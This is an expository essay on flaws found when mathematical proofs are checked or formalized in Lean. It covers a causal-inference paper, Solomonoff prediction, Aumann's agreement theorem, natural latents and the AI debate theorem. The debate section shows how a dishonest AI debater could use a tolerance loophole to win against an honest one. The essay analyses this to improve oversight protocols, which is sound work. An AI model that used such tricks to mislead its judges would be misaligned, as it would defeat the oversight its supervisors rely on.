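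Proposition 3.3 expresses $\theta$ as the product of two factors that can be estimated from data. The first is the average effect per unit of $\|U\|^\alpha$, calculated from the observed outcomes of regions with and without the investment. The second is the limit of the average of $(\|U\|/t)^\alpha$ over storms with $\|U\| > t$. The proposition assumes that $D$ is independent of the potential outcomes for regions with the same $X$, and that $U$ is independent of $X$ and $D$.

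The tool's reviewer found a counterexample with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$. The severity $W = \|U\|$ is at least 1 and exceeds $w$ with probability $w^{-3}$. A fair coin decides $D$, and $Y(0)$ is always 0. In regions with $D = 1$, $Y(1)$ equals $W$. In regions with $D = 0$, $Y(1)$ equals

$$T(W) = (1-W^{-3})^{-1/3}.$$

The function $T$ reverses the order of the severities but keeps their distribution. It turns a severity of 10 into about 1.0003 and a severity of 1.001 into about 6.9. Because $W$ and $T(W)$ have the same distribution, $Y(1)$ is independent of $D$, and both of the paper's assumptions hold.

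The observed outcome is $W$ in regions with $D = 1$ and 0 in the others, so the first factor is 1. The second is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{W}{t} \,\middle|\, W > t\right] = \int_t^\infty \frac{w}{t}\cdot\frac{3t^3}{w^4}\,dw = \frac{3}{2},$$

and the printed formula gives 3/2. But the true effect averages over all regions. For the half with $D = 1$, $Y(1)/t$ averages 3/2. For the other half, $T(W)$ is close to 1 in a severe storm, so $Y(1)/t$ goes to 0. The true value is therefore 3/4. At $t = 10$ the average is already down to 0.80.

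The error is in the first line of the proof, which replaces the average of $Y(d)$ at a given location and severity with the average among regions that actually had $D = d$. This step requires exogeneity given both $X$ and $U$, meaning that among regions with the same location and severity, the average of $Y(d)$ is the same whether $D$ is 1 or 0.

The two printed assumptions do not imply this, as two fair coin flips show. The first coin is independent of the second, and so is whether the coins match. But once the first coin is known, the second determines whether they match. In the counterexample, $U$ corresponds to the first coin, $D$ to the second, and $Y(1)$ to whether they match.

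The missing condition is natural and holds whenever treatment is assigned at random among regions with the same $X$, independently of potential outcomes and severity jointly. Tan and colleagues simulated the data for their experiments this way, so the experiments could not have revealed the error. In an observational study, researchers would have to argue for the stronger condition, but the printed proposition implies that they don't need it.

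The reviewer also found three smaller errors in the same proof:

- It needs $\alpha < \beta$, which the proposition does not state. Without this, the second factor can be infinite.
- It announces that the second factor is $\alpha/(\beta-\alpha)$ but then derives $\beta/(\beta-\alpha)$. The first expression would be 1/2 in the counterexample, which is impossible for an average of values above 1.
- It infers uniform integrability, which allows a limit to move inside an average, from the fact that the averages are bounded. Bounded averages don't guarantee this, as the earlier counterexample to moving a limit inside an integral shows. Here the step is easy to fill, because $\alpha < \beta$ also keeps the average of a slightly higher power bounded, and that is enough.

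The repaired proposition keeps the formula and adds the conditions the proof uses. It assumes that $\alpha < \beta$, that the stronger exogeneity holds, that both treatments have positive probability at every location, and that certain averages are finite.

### Convergence rates that were too fast

Other errors concern how quickly the paper's estimates approach the true value. Lemma A.1 covers the Hill estimator, which estimates $1/\beta$ by averaging the logarithms of the ratios of the $k$ largest observations to the $(k+1)$-th largest. The rule for choosing $k$ includes values up to $n$, but a sample of $n$ has no observation number $n+1$. The proof also uses the outcome's exponent $\alpha$ in a density where the tail exponent $\beta$ belongs. It switches back to $\beta$ a few lines later, so this was probably a slip of notation.

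The estimator in the proof also differs from the one in the paper's algorithm, which compares each observation with the next one down instead of with the $(k+1)$th largest. Most of the terms then cancel, leaving only the logarithm of the ratio of the largest observation to the $(k+1)$th largest, divided by $k$. If severities follow an exact power law and $k = 100$, the algorithm's estimate averages about 5% of the true $1/\beta$. The paper's description of its experiments gives the correct formula, so Tan and colleagues probably did not run the algorithm as printed.

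Repairing the lemma weakened it. The printed error shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+\beta)}$, but the repaired rate is $n^{-1/3}$ when $\beta < 1$, which is slower.

Lemma A.2 has a more serious problem. It bounds the random error of an average over the extreme observations, but its rate requires the averaged quantity to have bounded variance, which the paper's assumptions do not guarantee. The reviewer's counterexample adds noise from a stable distribution with index 3/2, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. The average of $m$ such values has an error of order $m^{-1/3}$ instead of the usual $m^{-1/2}$. If about $n^{2/5}$ of the $n$ observations are extreme enough to use, the true error is of order $n^{-2/15}$, which is larger than the lemma's bound of order $n^{-1/5}$.

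With a million observations, those orders are 0.16 and 0.06. Their ratio grows only like $n^{1/15}$, so a simulation could easily miss the growth. But the ratio grows without limit, and the probability that the printed bound holds goes to zero. The repaired lemma replaces this term with one that allows for infinite variance.

Another error repaired in the same lemma resembles the one in Adam's convergence proof. The paper assumes that an approximation error $e(t)$ goes to zero as the threshold $t$ rises, and it uses $e(t)$ to bound the error for all storms more severe than $t$. This works only if $e$ never increases. The repaired lemma instead uses the largest value of $e$ at or beyond $t$.

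*PaperFormalizer* traces the five failures to two independent sources, Proposition 3.3 and Lemma A.1, because the other three results depend on the proposition. One of those three, Lemma A.2, also has an error of its own. Its infinite-variance counterexample has nothing to do with exogeneity, so the lemma would need revision even if Proposition 3.3 had been correct. The other two, both corollaries, had no errors of their own but had to be restated to match the revised results.

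The prose review found these errors before the Lean proofs were written. Lean mainly confirmed that the repaired results follow from their new hypotheses. The paper's code is about 26,000 lines long, and it assumes one convergence rate from another paper without proving it. Writing the statements in Lean also raised four questions that only the authors could answer, such as whether a constant may depend on the sample size. The tool made 94 other interpretations explicit, most of which a human reader would have supplied without noticing.

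### Textbook results and new research

In the textbook cases, formalization mostly exposed conditions that the authors had left out or stated elsewhere, and the theorems still held. The same was true of Zhang's Lean proofs for Q-learning. In the three papers of new research, some statements did not hold as printed, and 20 of the 48 results (42%) needed revision.

The most likely reason is that textbook results have been proved many times in different ways. When the elementary proof about decision stumps turned out to have a gap, a general theory already implied the conclusion. Proposition 3.3 had only one proof, so an error in that proof could easily mean that the statement was false. Researchers also choose which classical results to formalize, and Coretto deliberately chose ones that were not in doubt.

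But the projects applied different standards. Coretto checked whether a condition appears anywhere in the cited sources and whether their conclusions are true. *PaperFormalizer* tested each statement, including lemmas in the appendix, against the assumptions printed with it. By that standard, some textbook theorems fail too. van Erven notes that two theorems in the book by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David hold only if a measure of the classifiers' complexity is at least 1, and that another theorem lacks the words "for all $h \in H$". Half of the proof of a fourth theorem is incorrect because it establishes learnability only for $\varepsilon = 1/8$ and $\delta = 1/7$, then cites a result that requires it for all values. Citing a different result from the same book fixes this.

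The missing exogeneity condition also resembles the conditions missing from textbooks, since most readers would accept it once they saw it. The convergence rates are a different case, because the authors accepted weaker conclusions. The 42% combines both kinds of revision, and *PaperFormalizer* does not say how many of the 15 revised results on neural causal models were false.

The 48 results also come from only three papers, which the developers chose from their own work, and errors spread from one result to others in the same paper. The share of results that needed revision was 71% in one paper, 52% in another and zero in the third. Three papers are too few to estimate how often new research passes this kind of check without correction.

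## Theorems about ideal reasoners: Solomonoff prediction and Aumann agreement

Close checking usually confirms textbook theorems, but not always. A 1997 textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi contains a false theorem about an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem on when rational people can disagree is true, but its usual statement omits assumptions the proof needs.

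### A predictor that mixes every model

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting the next bit of a sequence from the bits before it. A model $\nu$ gives every finite string $x$ a probability $\nu(x)$ that the data begin with $x$. As Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, explains, the predictor can be written as a weighted sum of models,

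$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so simple models get more weight. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

A mixture of two models shows how Solomonoff prediction learns. The mixture starts with half its weight on a fair coin and half on the model "always 1". After ten 1s, the fair coin has assigned the data a probability of 1/1,024 and "always 1" has assigned it 1, so the mixture predicts another 1 with probability 0.9995. If a 0 comes instead, the weight on "always 1" falls to zero, and the mixture gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each from then on.

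Solomonoff's sum covers every model that a program can approximate from below, by computing lower bounds that keep improving. Solomonoff originally included only proper probability distributions. Leonid Levin later added semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Without semimeasures in the sum, no program could approximate $M$ itself from below.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if the data come from any computable distribution $\mu$, the predictions of $M$ converge to those of $\mu$ with probability 1. $M$ includes $\mu$ with some positive weight $w$, so $M(x) \geq w\,\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. The expected squared errors over all steps therefore sum to at most $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1/w)$, and because this sum is finite, the errors must approach zero. If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347.

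The same argument works for other weights. A predictor in this class is called universal if it satisfies such an inequality for every model in the sum, and there are many universal predictors.

### From almost every sequence to every random one

"With probability 1" allows exceptions. Every particular infinite sequence of fair coin flips has probability zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any one of them. On the sequence of all 1s, for example, the probability $M$ assigns to the next bit being 1 approaches 1, although the correct probability for a fair coin is 1/2.

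Nobody would call that sequence random, and Per Martin-Löf's definition excludes it. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test for patterns that a program could carry out, such as a test for the right share of 1s. Levin found an equivalent condition. For a sequence $\omega$, let

$$r_n = \frac{M(\omega_1 \dots \omega_n)}{\mu(\omega_1 \dots \omega_n)}.$$

The sequence is random with respect to $\mu$ if $r_n$ never exceeds some constant. If the sequence is all 1s and $\mu$ is a fair coin, the denominator of $r_n$ is $2^{-n}$ while the numerator stays above a fixed positive number, so $r_n$ grows without limit.

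The set of random sequences has probability 1, and so does the set of sequences on which $M$ succeeds. This doesn't imply that $M$ succeeds on every random sequence, even though $M$ appears in the definition of randomness, because two sets can each have probability 1 without one containing the other.

Li and Vitányi's theorem states that the predictions converge on exactly the random sequences, and they repeated it in a 2000 article. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, pointed out a gap. The proof assumes that if $r_n$ is bounded, it has a limit. A limit would be enough, because

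$$\frac{r_n}{r_{n-1}} = \frac{M(\omega_n \mid \omega_1 \dots \omega_{n-1})}{\mu(\omega_n \mid \omega_1 \dots \omega_{n-1})},$$

and when $r_n$ approaches a positive limit, the ratio of consecutive terms approaches 1. But a bounded sequence can also oscillate forever. If $r_n$ alternated between 1 and 2, $M$ would give the next bit twice the correct probability at one step and half of it at the next.

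Two other approaches to proving the theorem could not work either. Vladimir Vovk had proved in 1987 that the predictions of two computable distributions converge on any sequence that is random with respect to both, but his result doesn't apply here because $M$ is not computable. Hutter also showed that the inequality $M(x) \geq w\,\mu(x)$, which is enough to prove Solomonoff's theorem, is not enough to prove this one. He offered 128 euros for a solution.

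### A random sequence that defeats the predictor

Hutter and Muchnik (2007) proved in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that the stronger claim is false for some universal predictors. They first published the result in 2004 in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, which gives an explicit construction for a fair coin. The construction is easiest to picture if you read each infinite sequence of bits as a binary number between 0 and 1.

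1. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest number whose first $n$ bits have probability at most $2^{-n}$ under $M$, for every $n$. Then $r_n$ never exceeds 1, so $\alpha$ is random.
2. Let $\nu$ be a model that spreads probability evenly over the numbers below $\alpha$ and gives none to the numbers above it. A program can approximate $\alpha$ from below, so it can also approximate $\nu$ from below, and $\nu$ is one of the models in the sum.
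3. Whenever the next bit of $\alpha$ is 0, a 1 in its place would lead to a number above $\alpha$. So $\nu$ predicts 0 with certainty, when the correct probability is 1/2.
4. Build a new predictor with weight 8/9 on $\nu$ and 1/9 on $M$. It is still universal, because it contains $M$.

Whenever the next two bits of $\alpha$ are 0 and then 1, the new predictor gives that 0 a probability of at least 2/3. Each pair of bits is equally common in a random sequence, so this happens at a quarter of all steps, and the predictions do not converge to 1/2. At each of these steps $r_n$, now computed with the new predictor, rises by at least a third. Since $\alpha$ is random, $r_n$ also stays bounded, so it must fall at other steps, an oscillation that the textbook proof did not account for.

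Hutter and Muchnik report that even an arbitrarily small contamination with $\nu$ can ruin convergence, so a predictor doesn't need to put 8/9 of its weight on such a strange model to fail. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that every universal mixture, whatever its weights, fails on some random sequence. They left open whether a universal predictor that can't be written as a mixture might succeed. Their examples concern a fair coin. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended Hutter and Muchnik's result to other computable distributions that satisfy a boundedness condition.

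The other half of the textbook theorem, that the predictions converge only on random sequences, is also false. According to Lattimore and Hutter, there is a nonrandom sequence on which every universal predictor converges to the fair coin's probabilities.

Several positive results remain:

- Solomonoff's theorem still holds with probability 1, for every universal predictor and every computable distribution.
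- Every universal predictor converges to 1/2 on sequences that are "2-random" for a fair coin. This is a stricter standard, in which the tests may also use the answer to the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop.
- Hutter and Muchnik built another predictor, $W$, that does converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. It cuts off any semimeasure whose total probability falls short of 1, including $\nu$. The price is that $W$ is not universal, and nobody has established how fast it converges on individual sequences.

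The failure has no practical effect for someone who flips a real coin, because the probability of getting $\alpha$, or any other sequence on which $M$ fails, is zero. The error matters for arguments that require $M$ to succeed on every random sequence, such as the case for treating $M$ as a perfect learner.

### Why common knowledge forces agreement

Aumann's theorem is about two people who start with the same probabilities, called priors, and update them on different information to get new probabilities, called posteriors. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. He called the result "mathematically trivial" once the framework is in place.

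In that framework, the world is in one of several states, and each person's information divides the states into cells. A person knows which cell contains the true state but can't tell apart the states in that cell. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, labeled here $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The true state is $a$, and the event $A$ occurs in $a$ and $d$.

| | Cells | Posterior for $A$ in each cell |
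|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Person 2 | $\{a,b,c\}$ and $\{d\}$ | 1/3 and 1 |

Here the two people disagree, and each knows the other's posterior. Person 1 knows that the state is $a$ or $b$, and in both states person 2's posterior is 1/3. Person 1's posterior is 1/2 in every state, so person 2 knows it. But person 2's posterior is not common knowledge. Person 2 considers $c$ possible, and in $c$ person 1 would consider $d$ possible, where person 2's posterior is 1.

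For the proof, let $P$ be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and consists of whole cells for both people. Something is common knowledge exactly when it is true throughout $P$. Suppose it is common knowledge that person 1's posterior is $q_1$. Then $p(A \cap C) = q_1\,p(C)$ for each of person 1's cells $C$ inside $P$, where $p$ is the shared prior. Adding up these equations gives

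$$p(A \cap P) = q_1\,p(P).$$

The same argument for person 2 gives $p(A \cap P) = q_2\,p(P)$, so $q_1 = q_2$.

Each person's posteriors within $P$ must average to the same number. In the example, $P$ contains all four states and the average is 1/2. Person 1's posterior is 1/2 everywhere, and person 2's averages $\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot 1 = \frac{1}{2}$. If person 2's posterior were the same throughout $P$, it would have to be 1/2 too.

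Aumann adds that people who keep telling each other their posteriors will end up agreeing. In the example, person 2 announces 1/3, which rules out $d$. Person 1 then announces that their posterior is still 1/2, which rules out $c$, because in state $c$ person 1 would have become certain that $A$ is false. That leaves person 2 with $a$ and $b$, and a posterior of 1/2.

Aumann also requires each cell to have positive probability, which keeps the posteriors well defined and leaves at most countably many cells to add up. This excludes some natural cases, such as a person reading an exact temperature, because each exact value typically has probability zero. Green (2010), in *Events Concerning Knowledge*, points out that with uncountably many cells, the event that a person knows something may have no defined probability, so the theorem doesn't apply.

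### A Lean proof and a headline

In 2026 Axiom Math and the Harvard economist Scott Kominers formalized Aumann's agreement theorem in Lean. According to Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Axiom's system flagged "an assumption Aumann stated but never actually proved", and work in information economics and merger guidelines depended on that assumption.

Kominers himself put it more mildly, telling Fortune (2026) that people hadn't noticed the relevance of "something that was under the surface". The colleagues he called replied that it made sense and that "Aumann knows this".

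A proof only has to show that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, so leaving an assumption unproved doesn't make the proof wrong. Fortune's description is too vague to identify which assumption the system flagged, but two statements in Aumann's paper fit the description.

One is a mathematical claim that links the formal definition of common knowledge to the everyday one. A state is reachable if a chain of overlapping cells, alternating between the two people, leads to it from the true state. Aumann states without proof that the reachable states are exactly the set $P$, but the proof is only a few lines long. Any cell that touches the reachable set lies inside it, so the set consists of whole cells for both people. Any other such set that contains the true state must include every cell in the chain, so the reachable set is the smallest one.

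The other assumption is that both people know how the other's information divides up the states, and that this too is common knowledge. Aumann calls this an "implicit assumption" and argues that it loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes what each person learns in it. A proof assistant can't settle that argument, which is about how to model people, but a Lean theorem can take the two partitions as given.

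Neither omission makes the theorem false. *Lean Pool* (2026) lists the formalization paper, *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*, by Kominers and four others, with the subtitle "Aumann's Theorem and Assumption Accounting in Lean", which suggests an inventory of assumptions more than the discovery of an error. Axiom Math's code page, *Agree to Disagree*, reports no flaw in the theorem. It contains the AI prover's output, a version that people cleaned up by hand, and a second theorem about beliefs that fall short of knowledge.

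The computer scientist Scott Aaronson heard a talk about the Lean proof at a workshop in Paris. In the comments on *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, he asked what the proof had taught anyone that wasn't already well known. One reader answered that the two people don't need the same prior for everything, only the same probability for $A$ conditional on $P$.

This is correct but close to restating the conclusion. If the two people have different priors $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first half of Aumann's proof shows that $q_1 = p_1(A \mid P)$ and $q_2 = p_2(A \mid P)$, so the weaker condition holds exactly when the posteriors are equal.

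### Four assumptions behind the usual statement

Philosophers had examined the theorem's assumptions before anyone wrote it in Lean. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four that the proof uses but the usual one-sentence statement doesn't mention. Each has to be common knowledge between the two people, and Aumann's framework builds each of them in:

- A particular prior is the one they share. (The framework has a single $p$ for all states.)
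- Each of them updates by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities. (The formula for the posteriors is this rule.)
- Anyone who knows something knows that they know it. (A person has the same information in every state of a cell.)
- They update only on true information. (The cell a person learns always contains the true state.)

Lederman argues that the usual reasons for these assumptions support only their truth, which is weaker than common knowledge of them. A change to Aumann's example shows why the difference matters for the first assumption. Split $d$ into $d_1$, where $A$ occurs, and $d_2$, where it doesn't. Let the prior be 0.2 for each of $a$, $b$ and $c$, 0.3 for $d_1$ and 0.1 for $d_2$. Person 1's posterior is still 1/2 in both cells, and person 2's is still 1/3 in $\{a,b,c\}$.

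Now suppose that in $d_1$ and $d_2$, person 2 has a different prior, which makes $d_2$ twice as likely as $d_1$. Person 2's posterior is then 1/3 in those states as well. Each person's posterior is now the same in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge. In the true state $a$, the two people have the same prior and both know it, yet person 1's posterior is 1/2 and person 2's is 1/3. The shared prior isn't common knowledge, because person 2 can't rule out $c$, where person 1 would consider $d_1$ and $d_2$ possible.

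This is a counterexample to the one-sentence statement but not to Aumann's formal proposition, which has only one prior. Adding the missing assumptions makes the sentence true, and the same proof applies. Li and Vitányi's theorem, however, was precisely stated but false, and fixing it requires a stricter definition of randomness or a different predictor.

The omitted assumptions matter most to people who try to infer from a disagreement which assumption failed. John Harsanyi had argued that rational people with the same information should have the same probabilities. Aumann remarked that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". The one-sentence statement of the theorem assumes only a shared prior and common knowledge of opinions, so if these people's opinions are common knowledge, only the shared prior is left to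 reject. Lederman's list includes other assumptions that could fail, such as common knowledge that both people update correctly. Aumann had already mentioned that people may suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating their posteriors, in which case this assumption fails.

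## Corrected theorems in alignment research

Aumann's theorem assumes that two people describe the world with the same set of states. A person and an AI system might describe it with different concepts, and alignment researchers want to know when they can translate one set of concepts into the other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. It gives conditions that guarantee that one agent's latents are a function of the other's. Wentworth and Lorell had expected to build on a related theorem, but it relied on a false lemma.

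### Natural latents

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be photographs of the same coin, taken by two cameras, and let the latent $\Lambda$ be the side that faces up. Write $I(A;B \mid C)$ for the information that $B$ adds about $A$, on average, for someone who already knows $C$. A natural latent satisfies three conditions up to a small error $\varepsilon$:

- $I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) \leq \varepsilon$, so the first photograph adds almost nothing about $\Lambda$ to the second;
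- $I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) \leq \varepsilon$, so the second adds almost nothing to the first;
- $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) \leq \varepsilon$, so for someone who knows $\Lambda$, the photographs say almost nothing about each other.

The first two conditions express redundancy and the last expresses mediation. A latent can satisfy all three and still contain irrelevant randomness. For example, "the side that faces up, plus the roll of an unrelated die" satisfies them, even though the photographs don't show the die. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents stochastic. A latent $\Gamma$ is deterministic if each photograph alone nearly determines it, so the remaining uncertainties $H(\Gamma \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Gamma \mid X_2)$ are small.

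Deterministic latents make translation simple. If one agent has a deterministic latent $\Gamma$ and the other has any latent $\Lambda$ that satisfies mediation, then

$$H(\Gamma \mid \Lambda) \leq I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Gamma \mid X_1) + H(\Gamma \mid X_2).$$

When the right side is close to zero, anyone who knows $\Lambda$ can work out $\Gamma$. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an outside reader's independent proof of the paper's theorem of this kind.

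In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, with a comparable error. In August they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and wrote that they expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". Their September announcement of *Natural Latents* mentioned the result as background to the new paper.

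### An approximation that scaling could not rescue

The August proof starts by replacing $\Lambda$ with a new latent $\Lambda'$, drawn at random from the distribution of $\Lambda$ given $X_2$ alone. This makes one redundancy error exactly zero. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell had claimed that the other one grows at most ninefold:

$$I(\Lambda';X_2 \mid X_1) \leq 9\varepsilon.$$

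Each of these errors is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(P\|Q) = \sum P \ln(P/Q)$, which measures how badly $Q$ predicts data that come from $P$. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so small divergences from $P$ to $Q$ and from $Q$ to $R$ don't guarantee a small one from $P$ to $R$. The proof therefore used the Hellinger distance, the square root of $H^2(P,Q) = \sum(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q})^2$, which obeys it. When $Q/P$ is close to 1 for every outcome, $D$ is approximately $2H^2$, so a divergence of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a Hellinger distance of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. Three such steps cover a distance of at most $3\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, which converts back to a KL divergence of $9\varepsilon$.

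To justify its approximation, the proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* first mixed $\Lambda$ with a meaningless constant, which shrinks every error by the same factor, and then treated the errors as arbitrarily small. But the mixing multiplies the relevant probabilities in $P$ and $Q$ by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. As Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood pointed out in the comments, the terms that the proof discards don't become negligible. Since $D \geq H^2$ always holds, a small KL divergence $D$ implies a small Hellinger distance $H$, but the proof's last step requires the reverse.

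Gillen and Harwood gave their counterexample as computer code. A smaller one uses two sensors that nearly always agree:

| First sensor | Second sensor | Probability | $\Lambda$ | $\Lambda'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, about equally likely |
| 0 | 1 | one in a million | always 0 | 0 or 1, about equally likely |
| 0 | 0 | the rest | always 0 | always 0 |

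$\Lambda$ depends only on the first sensor, so one redundancy error is zero. The other is about 0.69 millionths. In the middle row, $\Lambda'$ is 1 half the time, although someone who knows only that the first sensor reads 0 would give this a probability of about one in a million. KL divergence penalizes such surprises heavily, and the new error is 6.7 millionths, or 9.7 times the old one. Making the middle row a thousand times rarer adds about 5 to this ratio, so no constant can replace the 9. (The theorem requires every probability to be positive, but replacing the zeros with tiny positive numbers hardly changes the errors.)

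If the middle row has a probability of 1%, the ratio is only about 3, which helps explain why numerical tests were misleading. Wentworth and Lorell had searched for the worst case and found a ratio of around 4. Their search also found some larger violations, which they attributed to numerical error. Gillen and Harwood made the same assumption at first. One of them spent a full day looking for the bug in his own code, because by then they had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step.

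They reported the error in mid-October 2025, about two months after publication. Wentworth and Lorell began checking it at once and posted their progress under the report. They soon estimated a more than 80% chance that it was "a fundamental and fatal flaw" for much of their theory, and they extended the counterexample to show that the ratio has no upper limit.

### What replaced the lemma

Wentworth and Lorell first proved a weaker result, with some help from a language model. If $\Lambda$ is redrawn from one observation and then redrawn again from the other, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the final one is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. This bound averages over the original data instead of the redrawn data. In the sensor example, $\Lambda$ is never 1 in the middle row of the original data, so the large surprise never occurs.

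On 31 October Lorell proved a version of the false lemma with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. This divergence is at most $\ln 2$, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality. In Lorell's version, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the three original errors. The main theorem for KL divergence remained unproved.

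Gillen and Harwood tried to prove the theorem themselves in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). They observe that three deterministic latents are always available: a constant, a copy of $X_1$ and a copy of $X_2$. The best of these has an error no larger than the smallest of $I(X_1;X_2)$, $H(X_1 \mid X_2)$ and $H(X_2 \mid X_1)$. They hoped to complete the proof by showing that every stochastic latent has an error of at least a fixed fraction of that minimum.

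A commenter ruled this out with two strings of $2k$ coin flips that share their first $k$ flips and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, yet each of the three quantities equals $k$ bits. Gillen and Harwood accepted the counterexample. It refuted their plan but not the theorem, which they still believed. In their searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

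In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a Lean proof that for any stochastic latent, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Readers working with AI models have since lowered the constant to 96. One of them also reported a case that requires a constant of at least 1.948, so the earlier searches had again missed the worst case. Lorell gave no prose version because the argument was too ugly to read. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the proof appeared, and the proof also works for that version, which makes a misformalization less likely.

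The theorem turned out to be true, although its first proof relied on a false lemma and nobody could repair it. The case fits Branwen's remark that wrong proofs often have correct conclusions, as does Kempe's four-color argument. But nobody knew the theorem was true for ten months, and the proven constant is still far worse than the one in the invalid proof.

### The debate theorem and its Lean version

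Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too long for people to check in full. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a judge examines only the point in dispute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a theorem about debates over a computation of $T$ steps, some of which ask for a yes-or-no human judgment. People may disagree, so each of these questions has some probability of getting a "yes". Debater A claims that the computation outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and debater B disputes this.

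1. At each step, A states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. The debaters jointly draw a random number, which fixes the bit according to A's probability.
3. B can stop the debate at any step. The judge then samples human judgments on that step alone, and B wins if A's probability is off by at least $1/4d$, where $d$ is about $150K$. Otherwise A wins.
4. If B never stops the debate, the last bit decides it.

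The number $K$ limits how sensitive the computation is to changes in human judgment. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most $\eta$, the probability of a final "yes" can shift by at most $K\eta$. The conference version, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), contrasts an average of many people's answers, which has a small $K$, with the question of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. For example, if each of 1,000 people's probability of saying "yes" rises from 0 to 0.001, the probability of an odd count rises from 0 to 0.432, so $K$ is at least 432.

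According to the theorem, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent. The honest debater does work of order $K^2 T \log T$, and the judge needs on the order of $K^2$ human judgments, however long the computation is. The idea of the proof is that if B can't catch A, A's probabilities are off by at most about $1/d$. The final probability is then off by at most about $K/d$, or 1/150, so it stays below 2/5 when the true probability of "yes" is below 1/3. With the printed constants, the judge needs about 20 million human judgments even for $K = 1$.

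Geoffrey Irving formalized the theorem in Lean and announced the result in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), where he called it "a fairly simple theorem". His main purpose was to learn Lean 4, and he reported no error in the paper. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, and the paper itself list several differences:

- The Lean version proves that the honest debater wins, but for running time it counts only the questions to the oracle that stands in for human judgment. It does not cover memory use.
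- It takes random numbers from outside instead of having the debaters produce them jointly.
- It requires the sensitivity condition only for the question under debate, whereas the paper requires it for every possible question. This makes the theorem slightly stronger.
- Its constants differ from the printed ones, and the paper advises readers, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants".

The 2024 conference version repeats this advice but still prints the old constants. The advice is also good because the printed protocol has a loophole. $K$ limits only the effect of errors about human judgments, but the tolerance of $1/4d$ also applies to ordinary computing steps, where the correct probability is exactly 0 or 1.

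Suppose a program makes no queries. It reads a bit that starts at 0, writes the same value back 7,500 times, and outputs it. $K$ can be 1, so $d$ is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600. If A is dishonest, it can claim at every step that a 0 turns into a 1 with probability 1/750. If B stops the debate, A wins because the claim is within the tolerance. If B never stops it, the bit almost certainly becomes 1 at some point and stays there, so A also wins.

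The judge can close this loophole by recomputing ordinary steps exactly. But a dishonest A could also give slightly high probabilities the first time a question comes up and slightly low ones later, which would mislead a program that compares early answers with late ones. Neither trick refutes the theorem, which requires only that some protocol work. In Irving's code, each bit is the answer to a query about the whole list of earlier bits. The code has no separate computing steps or repeated queries, so $K$ has to account for errors at every step. $K$ would be large for both programs, and the theorem would guarantee little about them.

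The formal statement Irving posted, with "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5", also confused the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who asked whether these were marks out of 5. Irving explained that both were probabilities of success and called that version "pretty lazy". The paper gives soundness as 2/5 because it counts how often a dishonest A wins rather than loses, so the two statements agree.

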